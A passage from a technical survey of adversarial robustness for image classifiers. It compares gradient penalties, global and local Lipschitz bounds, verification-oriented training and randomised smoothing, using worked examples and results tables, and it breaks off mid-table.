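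h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

in front of an ordinary, vulnerable classifier, where ⌈cx⌉ means cx rounded up to a whole number. With c = 255, this merely rounds each pixel to 8-bit precision. Perturbations larger than a few steps pass through almost unchanged, so the classifier is about as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost surely misses them. Every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the classifier as constant.

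CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction q of each step, their slope is 1/q, and a random point lands on one with probability q. For a single pixel and q = 0.001, the slope is 1,000, and a thousand random samples all miss the ramps 37% of the time. Reducing q to 0.000001 raises the slope to a million and the chance of missing to 99.9%. Sampling therefore becomes less likely to detect the true Lipschitz constant as that constant grows. An image with thousands of pixels gives more chances to hit a ramp, but making the ramps narrower offsets this.

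Goodfellow built the staircase counterexample by hand, and ordinary training may never produce such a function. The penalised Swin network also withstood a test that included Square Attack, which uses no gradients and can cross such steps. Still, the counterexample shows that sampled gradients are not a proof, however many points one samples.

Finlay and Oberman's estimates illustrate the problem in trained networks. They estimated ω(ε) by sampling and used CLEVER's statistical method to extrapolate to the maximum. For their more strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the resulting bound implied at most 55.30% error at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but their attacks produced an error rate of 58.69%.

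## Sensitivity away from the training points

A local penalty leaves steep regions in the network's function between the training examples. These do little harm if they are far from every input the network will receive, but near one of those inputs they allow a small perturbation to change the prediction.

### Three functions through two points

Take a single input, training points at −1 and +1, and target scores of −1 and +1. The sign of the score gives the predicted class. Write clip(z, −1, 1) for the function that returns z if z lies between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit otherwise. These three functions all hit both targets exactly:

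| | f(x) = x | g(x) = clip(10x, −1, 1) | h(x) = clip(100(x − 0.9), −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at both training points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Decision boundary | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| True radius at +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Global certificate at +1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With only one score, the prediction changes when the score moves by its own size, so the global certificate is |score|/L.

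A penalty on the squared slope at the training points equals 1 for f and 0 for g and h. It therefore ranks f last, although no function can have a true radius above 1 at both points. It also cannot distinguish g from h, although the boundary of h is ten times closer to +1. A zero local penalty does not imply robustness. (A penalty on the gradient of a squared-error loss would be zero for all three functions, because the error itself is zero.)

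Robustness does not require a small global constant either. The constant of g is ten times that of f, but both functions have the same boundary and the same true radii. Only the global certificate is smaller, at 0.1 instead of 1. A certificate based on the slopes inside a ball can reach 0.9 for g, because g is constant within 0.9 of +1, compared with 0.09 for h. But computing it requires a bound on the slope throughout the ball.

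### The slope that has to go somewhere

A function that rises by 2 over a distance of 2 has an average slope of 1, even if it has kinks, as g and h do. If the function is differentiable, its slope is 1 somewhere in between, by the mean value theorem. If the function is flat within a distance a of each training point, it must rise by 2 over the remaining distance of 2 − 2a, so its average slope there is 1/(1 − a). For g, a is 0.9 and the slope is 10.

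A penalty at the two points can therefore shift the slope elsewhere, but it can't remove the slope unless it also brings the two scores closer together. Halving both scores halves the slope everywhere and leaves the boundary where it was, so it doesn't improve robustness. A global limit of 1 prevents this shift, because any 1-Lipschitz function that hits both targets must equal f between them.

The same argument applies along a straight line between two images. Suppose the images are a distance D apart, and the score gap between their classes is M at one image and −M′ at the other. The gradient of the gap must then have length at least (M + M′)/D somewhere on the line.

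This requirement is mild for image data. Huster and colleagues give a distance of 4.58 between CIFAR-10 classes, so a margin of 10 at each end requires a slope of only 4.4. The ordinary ResNet that Brau and colleagues plotted had an average slope of about 146 between the image and the decision boundary.

Khromov and Singh trained a small ReLU network on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 signals of 40 numbers each, in ten classes. After 50,000 epochs, the largest Jacobian norm at any training example was 19.39, while the steepest average slope between any two training examples was 8.84. By Kirszbraun's theorem, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 8.84 gives the same scores at every training example, so more than half of the network's peak slope was avoidable. A penalty can remove this excess slope, but it can also increase the slope at inputs where it isn't measured.

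### Are the classes far enough apart?

A classifier can be correct throughout the balls around two images of different classes only if the balls do not overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* checked this condition by finding the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Data | Between training images | Between test and training images | Twice the usual attack radius |
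|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, though only narrowly for SVHN, where the distance is 0.094 and twice the radius is 0.062. The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy training images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The separation also depends on the labels. When the researchers assigned labels at random, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125.

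Huster and colleagues' cones already showed that separated classes allow an accurate and robust classifier. A second construction covers any number of classes. Let r be half the smallest distance between any two classes. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest value. The proof takes three steps:

1. At an input x of class y, f_y is 0 and every other fᵢ is at least 2.
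2. Moving x by a distance of at most r changes each distance by at most r, by the triangle inequality, and so changes each fᵢ by at most 1.
3. After the move, f_y is therefore at most 1 and every other fᵢ is at least 1. The prediction can at worst tie, and only at distance r exactly.

The theorem gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/r only in the balls around the data. But the triangle inequality holds for every pair of inputs, so each fᵢ has this constant over the whole input space. The existence of this classifier is therefore no reason to prefer local to global control. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, preferred local smoothness because earlier work had found that globally constrained networks fitted the data poorly.

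The construction also requires the distance from x to every possible member of a class, but a training set contains only some of them. To test whether standard networks could represent such a classifier, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* trained networks with access to the test images. These networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on the test sets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They had enough capacity to represent a robust classifier, so the difficulty lies in learning one from the training images alone.

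### Sensitivity at unseen test images

Yang and colleagues then compared how steep networks were around test images after different kinds of training. For each test image x, they searched the ℓ∞ ball for the input x′ that maximises

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

and averaged the results over the test set. The search took ten gradient steps and could miss the steepest direction, so the averages may be too low.

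The gradient penalty was Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference version. The comparison also included adversarial training and TRADES, which penalises the largest change in the output that an attack can find inside the ball around each training image. The table gives the average local constant at test images, along with accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on training and test images, in per cent. The TRADES rows are for the strongest penalty they tried:

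| Data | Training | Local constant, test | Attacked, training | Attacked, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 26.2 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 13.1 | 91.2 | 48.6 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 149.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | Gradient penalty | 40.8 | 20.8 | 17.7 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 13.0 | 72.5 | 55.1 |
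| SVHN | TRADES | 5.2 | 82.0 | 58.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 32,229 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Gradient penalty | 887 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 288 | 90.5 | 82.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES | 201 | 87.4 | 82.1 |

The penalty clearly has an effect beyond the training examples. It cut the local Lipschitz constant at test images by a factor of about 15 on CIFAR-10, 4 on SVHN and 36 on Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues did not measure the constants at training images, so their figures do not show how much less smooth the networks are at test images than at training images.

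Accuracy under attack partly shows where each method falls short. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network was only four percentage points more robust on training images than on test images, while the gap for adversarial training was 50 points. The penalised network was already fragile in the balls around its own training images, so small perturbations were a bigger problem for it than unseen images. The main problem for adversarial training was extending its robustness to unseen images.

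The constants do not reliably rank the methods by robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and adversarial training gave almost the same constant, but the adversarially trained network was twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, a TRADES network trained with a weaker penalty had a constant of 2,145, more than twice that of the network trained with the gradient penalty, but its accuracy under attack was 79.9%, compared with 62.1%. Differences in the size of the scores may explain these results, because robustness depends on the ratio of margin to slope, not on either alone. An average over images can also hide a few images around which the network is very steep.

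These results probably understate what a gradient penalty can achieve. Finlay and Oberman's own CIFAR-10 network was almost twice as accurate under attack at about the same radius, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher. Yang and colleagues were comparing smoothness and did not tune each method for its best result. Both groups also used ReLU networks, which are harder to train with a gradient penalty than networks with smooth activations.

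The methods that control a whole ball generalise less well, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduces the problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dropout lowered the Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 TRADES network from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised its accuracy under attack on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. It also shrank the gap in robustness between training and test images from 43 points to 26. But dropout does not always make a network smoother at unseen images. It raised the constant of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 26.2 to 31.6.

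On one small problem, the gradient penalty made the function steeper at unseen inputs. Yang and colleagues fitted smooth curves to 40 training points from Staircase, a synthetic regression problem that other researchers had designed to make adversarial training overfit. The errors are mean squared errors:

| Training | Training error | Test error | Test error under attack | Local constant, test |
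|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0059 | 0.019 | 0.193 | 1.29 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0059 | 0.219 | 0.412 | 1.45 |
| Adversarial | 0.0064 | 0.336 | 0.372 | 0.54 |
| TRADES | 0.0061 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.39 |

The penalty left the training error unchanged, but it raised the test error more than elevenfold and the local constant by 13%. One likely reason is that the penalty was on the gradient of the squared error. This gradient is twice the error times the slope of the curve, so it nearly vanishes wherever the curve passes close to a training point, however steep the curve is there. The penalty also applied only at the forty training points, which left long stretches of the curve unpenalised. The result comes from a single artificial dataset, but it shows that a local penalty can increase sensitivity elsewhere.

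### Between and beyond the images

Test images come from the same source as training images. Khromov and Singh measured Jacobian norms at adversarial images, noisy inputs and mixtures of images to find out how steep a network is on other kinds of input.

For the mixtures, they took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, found the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms, and averaged these images in pairs. The norms tended to be larger at the mixtures than at the training images, but by less than a factor of two. This increase is tiny compared with the gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the two bounds for ResNet-50.

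The largest norm found also depends on how many images one checks, because even among real images, those with the largest norms are rare. In random sets of 50,000 ImageNet training images, the largest norm was on average 21% below the largest in the full training set, and in sets of 400,000 it was still 6% below.

A second test used a small network trained on MNIST1D. Khromov and Singh evaluated its Jacobian at all the training and test examples and at a million mixtures of two examples, with weights from 10:90 to 50:50. The largest Jacobian norm across all these points was much closer to the largest at a training example than to the product of the layer norms.

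A dense search of the input space was feasible only in two dimensions. In the two-dimensional toy problem, the largest norm found by the search was 144.2, only slightly above the maximum of 135.8 at the training points. Doubling the side of the searched square did not turn up a larger one.

Khromov and Singh explain the close match by arguing that the network is steepest near the decision boundary, which runs close to the training points. In the toy problem, the boundary is close partly by design, because the 45 training points come from three overlapping clusters and some lie among points of another class. For image networks, they cite adversarial examples as evidence that the boundary is close to the data. But robust training aims to move the boundary away from the data, so their explanation weakens as that training succeeds.

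In the adversarial test, they moved CIFAR-10 training images by up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, using 1,000 steps of PGD. They did this for six convolutional networks that differed only in width:

| Width | Largest norm, training images | Largest norm, attacked images | Largest average slope from image to attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | 507.0 |
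| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | 86.8 |

The largest norm at the attacked images was always within 6% of the largest norm at the originals. The steepest average slope over an attack was about four fifths of the largest norm at an image. So in these networks, the steepness at the images is a good guide to the steepness nearby.

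The out-of-distribution test used MNIST1D examples with added Gaussian noise, and the largest norms did not change significantly. The test did not cover other departures from the training data, such as natural inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

None of the networks in these tests had been trained to have small gradients at the points where Khromov and Singh measured them. Without a penalty, there is no particular reason for the function to be flatter at a training example than right next to it, so gradients at the examples are representative of those nearby. A penalty can make them unrepresentative. For g and h, the same measurement would give 0 at the training points, although the true Lipschitz constants are 10 and 100. The gradient of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised ImageNet network also rose sharply a short distance from the images.

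Khromov and Singh trained one set of networks with a sensitivity penalty, the largest Jacobian norm over the whole MNIST1D training set, which they recomputed every epoch. The test loss improved, while the product of the layer norms hardly changed. That product is too loose a bound to show whether the networks stayed steep away from the training data, and Khromov and Singh did not report gradients there for these networks. Repeating their search between and beyond the images on a penalised network would test this.

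### Extreme gradients under a penalty

Even among ordinary images, a low average can hide a few very large gradients. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, compared the whole distribution of input-gradient sizes on MNIST. Besides an input-gradient penalty and spectral normalisation, they tested their own method, DREG. It penalises the Jacobian of every layer's output with respect to the input, again only at training examples. These are the averages over three runs for their largest ReLU network:

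| Method | Accuracy | Mean gradient | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.97 | 0.102 | 3.63 | 8.35 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 97.88 | 0.108 | 3.76 | 9.06 |
| DREG | 97.24 | 0.082 | 1.68 | 2.97 |
| Spectral normalisation | 95.90 | 0.082 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Extreme gradients remained under the input-gradient penalty, but the penalty did not lower the mean gradient either. The mean was slightly higher than with no penalty. The penalty was probably too weak to have an effect, so this result is poor evidence about effective penalties. Martnishn and Anderson write that the 99th percentile under this penalty can be nearly four times that under DREG, but the largest ratio between matched networks in their results is about three.

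In the other two rows of the table, DREG and spectral normalisation reached the same mean gradient, but the maximum under DREG was more than three times as large. This is expected if a local penalty lowers the mean gradient while a global constraint limits its supremum. Spectral normalisation reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, and DREG by less than one.

DREG cut the maximum by almost two thirds in this network, so a local penalty can reduce extreme gradients. But in a smaller network with polynomial activations, DREG raised the maximum from 12.5 to 19.7 while reducing the mean from 0.135 to 0.092. With only three runs, a single unusual network could account for much of that rise.

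### Penalties between the samples: the GAN debate

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces artificial samples and a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network is called a critic and must be 1-Lipschitz. The largest difference such a critic can achieve between its average scores for real and generated samples equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated samples would have to move to match the real ones.

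In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues proposed enforcing the Lipschitz constraint on the critic f with a gradient penalty. They draw a real sample and a generated one independently, pick a random point x̂ on the line between them and penalise (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)². The penalty therefore measures the slope where the critic has to rise from generated to real samples, which a penalty at the samples alone could miss.

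Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, question why the gradient at these points should equal one. The theory supports this value only on lines between matched pairs, where the optimal transport plan would move the generated sample to the real one. Independent draws rarely produce such pairs. In one of their examples, the ideal critic's scores for an unmatched pair differ by only a seventh of the distance between the two samples.

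Petzka and colleagues also object that the theory assumes a differentiable critic. If the real data sit at 0 and the generated samples at −1 and 1, the ideal critic is 1 − |x|, which has a kink at the real data. A smooth approximation has to flatten out there, and the penalty increases as its gradient norm falls below one. They therefore penalise only gradient norms above one, with the term max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)².

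Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs*, defend imposing the Lipschitz limit only on the lines between real and generated samples. The Wasserstein distance compares only real samples with generated ones, so the critic's scores need to satisfy the Lipschitz inequality only for those pairs. The generator also needs gradients that point from its samples towards the matching real ones, and a limit on these lines is enough for that. They conclude that spectral normalisation, which limits the critic everywhere, may be more restrictive than necessary.

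Zhou and colleagues criticise penalties on every sampled gradient. Because the penalty is soft, the critic's Lipschitz constant settles above one. Let W be the Wasserstein distance and ρ the strength of the penalty. A critic with constant k can reach a score difference of kW, so training maximises kW − (ρ/2)(k − 1)², which gives k = 1 + W/ρ. With W = 20 and ρ = 10, k is 3. The penalty then distorts the critic by also acting on points with gradients between 1 and 3, although only the largest gradient determines the constant. Zhou and colleagues instead penalise only the largest gradient in each training batch. They found this good enough in their experiments, although it can miss the largest gradient in the whole region.

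Computing the penalty between the samples would help with the three functions from the start of this section. At random points between −1 and +1, the average squared slope is 1 for f, 10 for g and 100 for h, so h now gets the largest penalty. But g still gets a larger penalty than f, although the two are equally robust. The penalty also doesn't depend on where the steep part is. The function clip(10(x − 0.85), −1, 1) has the same average as g, but its boundary is only 0.15 from the training point at +1.

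For a classifier, the lines between samples are not enough. A GAN's generator needs useful gradients only in the region between its samples and the real data, whereas an attacker can move an input in any direction. Consider a score with two inputs:

s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 100·max(0, |x₂| − 0.01)

If the training points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the gradient has length one everywhere on the line between them, so even the one-sided penalty is zero there. Yet changing x₂ by 0.02 is enough to move (−1, 0) to the decision boundary.

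## Bounds and penalties over a neighbourhood

A gradient penalty measures the slope at the centre of the ball of inputs that an attacker can reach, while a global constraint also restricts the network far outside that ball. Several methods instead bound or penalise the network's behaviour across the ball. They differ in whether they guarantee anything about the prediction and, if so, for which inputs.

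### Dropping units that cannot change

The function f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.1) + 50·max(0, x − 3) has a layerwise bound of about 71. When the input stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the second unit receives values between −3.5 and −2.5, so it outputs zero. Without this unit, the bound is 2, which is the true local Lipschitz constant.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, built this idea into training. For each image and radius ε, they use interval arithmetic to find lower and upper limits on each hidden unit's input over the ball. If the upper limit is zero or less, the unit's output is constant. They delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting a row or column cannot raise a spectral norm, so the local bound never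 exceeds the global one.

They also cap each ReLU at a learned threshold, so a unit whose input stays above the threshold is constant too. In their worked example, a network has three inputs and two hidden layers, each of which multiplies the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1 and caps the results at 1. The output is the sum of the last three units. The global bound is 3 · 3 · √3, or about 15.6. At the input (1, −1, 0) with ε = 0.1, the units in the first layer behave as follows:

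- The first receives 2.7 to 3.3 and always outputs 1.
- The second receives −2.2 to −1.8 and always outputs 0.
- The third receives −0.1 to 0.1, so its output can vary.

The second layer follows the same pattern. Only the third unit of each layer remains, and all its weights are 1, so the local bound is 1. Without the cap, the first unit would also remain and the bound would be 9√2, about 12.7. The cap also makes the network itself flatter, since the true local constant would be about 9.1 without the cap.

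In its simplest form, the training loss is the one used in Lipschitz-margin training, with the local bound replacing the global one. Huang and colleagues compared their method with BCP, an earlier method that combines interval limits with a global Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, the local bound raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 54.3% (the best of three runs, which averaged 54.0%) and clean accuracy from 65.7% to 70.7%. With MaxMin activations, certified accuracy reached 60.7%. These were good results in 2021, but LipNeXt now certifies 73.2% using only a global bound and no generated images.

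The gain depended on training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied the bound to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. On an ordinarily trained network, the local bound was 481 million and the global bound was 1.52 billion, both too large to be useful.

Local bounds take more computation because the reduced matrices differ from image to image. Training took 70 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 26 for BCP. With two rounds of power iteration per step from a random start, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy, probably because it had learned to exploit norm estimates that were too low. Two rounds were enough when Huang and colleagues stored each image's vectors and reused them in the next pass.

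The resulting certificate is a proof for the ball of radius ε around any input, but the bound has to be computed for each new input. Huang and colleagues saved time by first trying the global bound, which certified 51.0% of the test images. The network misclassified others, with or without an attack, which left 13.8% of the images for the local bound.

### A range of slopes for every unit

A unit that stays active throughout the ball is linear there, but Huang and colleagues' bound does not use this fact. Nor does deleting units help with smooth activations such as tanh, which are never exactly constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, cover both cases by calculating a range of possible slopes for every unit. For a given ball, their algorithm goes through the network layer by layer:

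1. Compute the value that each unit receives at the centre of the ball.
2. Bound how fast that value can change as the network's input moves.
3. Multiply this bound by the ball's radius to get the range of values the unit can receive.
4. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation over that range.
5. Use these slopes in a small semidefinite program, and pass the result to the next layer as a matrix.

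Suppose a ReLU unit has an input of −2 at the centre of the neighbourhood, and that this input changes at a rate of at most 3. Within a radius of 0.5, the input stays between −3.5 and −0.5, so the unit's slope is always 0. Within a radius of 1, the input can range from −5 to 1, so the slope can be 0 or 1. A tanh unit whose input stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, whereas a global estimate has to allow for any slope from 0 to 1.

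Xu and Sivaranjani prove that their method gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant over the ball. The amount of computation grows only linearly with depth, and a faster version replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula. As the ball shrinks, the estimates approach the norm of the Jacobian at its centre. They also compare a conventionally trained network with one trained for robustness, and report that the estimates closely match the networks' robustness.

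This method analyses a feedforward network after training. It could supply the proof that a gradient penalty lacks if the bound on the penalised network were small enough to be useful.

### Making a network easier to verify

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a prediction cannot change within a given ball. Its main difficulty is unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the ball. If the input z ranges from −1 to 1, a common method allows any output between a line below the ReLU and the line (z + 1)/2 above it. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the verifier allows values up to 0.5, and these errors accumulate over the layers.

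Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, avoid the error by replacing some unstable ReLUs with linear functions, a technique called linearity grafting. They start from an adversarially trained network and score each unit by multiplying the width of its input range by its largest weight into the units already selected in the next layer. They then replace high-scoring units and fine-tune the network with more adversarial training. An extra loss term pushes the remaining unstable units towards being always on or always off.

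These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | Adversarial | 80.1 | 63.0 | 36.7 |
| Four layers | With grafting | 71.1 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| 17 million parameters | Adversarial | 89.6 | 74.1 | 0.2 |
| 17 million parameters | With grafting | 68.9 | 55.8 | 51.4 |

Grafting made both networks less accurate under attack, but it made much more of their robustness provable. In the larger network, accuracy under PGD fell by 18 points while verified accuracy rose by 51.

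In the smaller network, the ℓ∞ local Lipschitz constant fell from 65.95 to 16.63. The choice of which units to replace made little difference here, although Han and Kim argue that it matters. Replacing the lowest-scoring units gave a constant of 17.49 and verified 51.7% of images.

They also state that replacing an unstable ReLU with a linear function of slope at most one cannot raise the local Lipschitz constant, but this is false in general. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, but replacing its second unit with x/2 gives |x|/2, whose Lipschitz constant is 0.5. The statement holds for a cruder bound that adds up the largest possible contribution of each unit, provided the new slope is between −1 and 1.

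Two methods that train directly on a verifier's bounds did better on the smaller network, with verified accuracies of 57.0% and 58.3% at similar clean accuracy. They took nearly five times as long to train as grafting without the extra loss term. On MNIST, Han and Kim's method verified 81.8% of images, well below the 95.3% of an earlier grafting method.

The proof in all these cases comes from running the verifier on one input at a time. Han and Kim ran it on 1,000 test images, for up to 300 seconds each. Grafting alone guarantees nothing about an input the verifier has not checked.

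### Searching for the steepest pair

A penalty can also compare the outputs at two points a finite distance apart. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, uses the penalty

max(0, ‖F(x + r) − F(x)‖ / ‖r‖ − K)

where K is the desired Lipschitz constant and r is the perturbation that makes the ratio largest. Unlike a gradient at x, this ratio can reflect a steep region some distance away. Take the three functions that pass through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). From the training point at 1, the largest ratio is 1 for f(x) = x, about 1.8 for g(x) = clip(10x, −1, 1) and about 18 for h(x) = clip(100(x − 0.9), −1, 1). The gradient at that point is zero for both g and h.

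Finding the worst r exactly is generally impractical, so Terjék approximates it:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Move x a tiny distance in that direction, and compute how the change in output depends on the perturbation.
3. Take the gradient of that change as the new direction.
4. Move x a randomly chosen distance in the new direction to get the second point.

The search matters because, in high dimensions, the slope between a random pair of points is usually far below the steepest slope. If a score is linear with gradient g, its slope in a random direction is typically about ‖g‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR image, that is about 1/55 of the steepest slope. Terjék suggests that this is why earlier penalties on pairs had worked only on toy problems.

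But the search can fail where the function is flat near x. For h at the training point 1, step 2 returns a gradient of zero, so the search has no direction to follow and can miss the ratio of 18. Even a successful search checks only one pair at a time, so it gives only a lower limit on the steepest slope. Terjék therefore describes the trained function as only approximately Lipschitz, and only around the points where training applies the penalty.

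Terjék used the penalty mainly for the critics in Wasserstein GANs, where it gave some of the best image-quality scores of its time on CIFAR-10. It takes about as much computation as a gradient penalty and more than spectral normalisation, but it works better with batch normalisation than spectral normalisation does.

### Random neighbours and prototypes

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses random pairs because they take little computation. In its classifier, a network φ turns an image into a short vector, called an embedding, and the classifier predicts the class of the nearest prototype, a learned example of a class. If the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance a and the nearest of any other class is at distance b, the embedding can move by up to (b − a)/2 without changing the prediction. If φ is L-Lipschitz around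 the image, the image can move by up to (b − a)/(2L). With a = 1, b = 3 and L = 10, this radius is 0.1.

This would be a certificate if L were a proven bound. Training instead adds Gaussian noise to each image x to get a neighbour y, and penalises

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²·‖x − y‖²)

Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032. The table gives the percentage of sampled pairs that exceeded this limit and the clean accuracy, for three strengths of the penalty. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

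| Penalty weight | CIFAR-10, pairs over limit | CIFAR-10, clean | Imagenette, pairs over limit | Imagenette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 78.1 | 98 | 76.4 |
| 10 | 95 | 75.5 | 55 | 66.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 67.0 | 13 | 30.7 |

Even the strongest penalty left many violations, and it ruined accuracy on Imagenette. Measurements with random noise also understate how far φ exceeds the limit. If φ were linear over the range of the noise, its root-mean-square stretch over random directions would be at most about a seventh of its largest stretch, because an embedding with 64 numbers can respond to at most 64 independent directions among the 3,072 of a CIFAR image. At the weight of 10 that Khan and colleagues chose, the average stretch was 0.081, so the largest would be at least 0.56, more than seventeen times the intended limit.

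The experiments compared three final classifiers (linear, support vector machine and prototype), each with and without the Lipschitz loss, but did not include other defences such as adversarial training. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the loss kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, while the accuracy of every classifier without the loss fell almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, an optimisation-based attack needed an average perturbation of 0.194 to fool the prototype classifier, with or without the loss. For the other two classifiers on CIFAR-10, the reported results conflict, with a clear gain against small perturbations in one part of the paper and no gain in another.

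The PGD attack used a single random start, so even the MNIST result needs a stronger test. Khan and colleagues also warn that the attack in their early experiments mistakenly maximised a loss that still included the Lipschitz term, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

Even a strict Lipschitz limit on sampled pairs would not by itself constrain the function between the samples. In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) treat sampled inputs as the nodes of a graph and find the outputs that minimise the loss while obeying a Lipschitz limit along every edge. In their demonstration, a new input gets the output of its nearest node. The function therefore jumps between neighbouring nodes with different outputs and has no finite Lipschitz constant, even if every pair of nodes obeys the limit.

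### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and gives a proof of robustness without restricting the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Let p(x) be the probability that the network returns class A for a noisy copy of x.

Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may leave the region that the network labels A. For a given p(x), the most can leave if that region is a half-space whose edge is perpendicular to δ. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) If the edge is at distance a from x, then p(x) = Φ(a/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After a move of length ‖δ‖ towards the edge, the probability is Φ((a − ‖δ‖)/σ). For any network, therefore,

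Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ

The same inequality holds in the other direction, so Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The probability p(x) has a constant of at most 0.4/σ, because the standard normal density never exceeds 0.4. Class A wins the vote as long as p is above one half, so the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

Smoothing does not require the original network to have a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a classifier on a line that switches class at x = 0 has no finite Lipschitz constant because its output jumps there. After smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of the class on the positive side is p(x) = Φ(x/σ). For positive x, the certified radius is exactly x, the true distance to the boundary.

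Sampling to estimate the vote can support a proof here, unlike sampling gradients, because the vote depends only on an average. A steep but narrow ramp barely affects that average, and statistical methods can bound the error in estimating it.

This limit determines how many copies the network has to classify. If all n copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can certify is then:

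| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Brau and colleagues see the high computing cost and the merely probabilistic guarantee as serious obstacles to using the method.

A larger σ also makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR image has a typical Euclidean length of 14, compared with a certified radius of 0.58 in the example above. The network usually needs training on noisy images to classify them well. The certificate applies to the vote at any input, but not to the network's prediction on a single clean copy.

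### The same network under different training

A direct test of the two main approaches would train one network under a global constraint and again under a gradient penalty, then attack both in the same way. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, but with adversarial training and TRADES instead of a gradient penalty. All the networks have six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the attack is a 100-step PGD at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The local bounds are averages over images, and accuracies are in per cent:

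| Training | Global bound | Local bound | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
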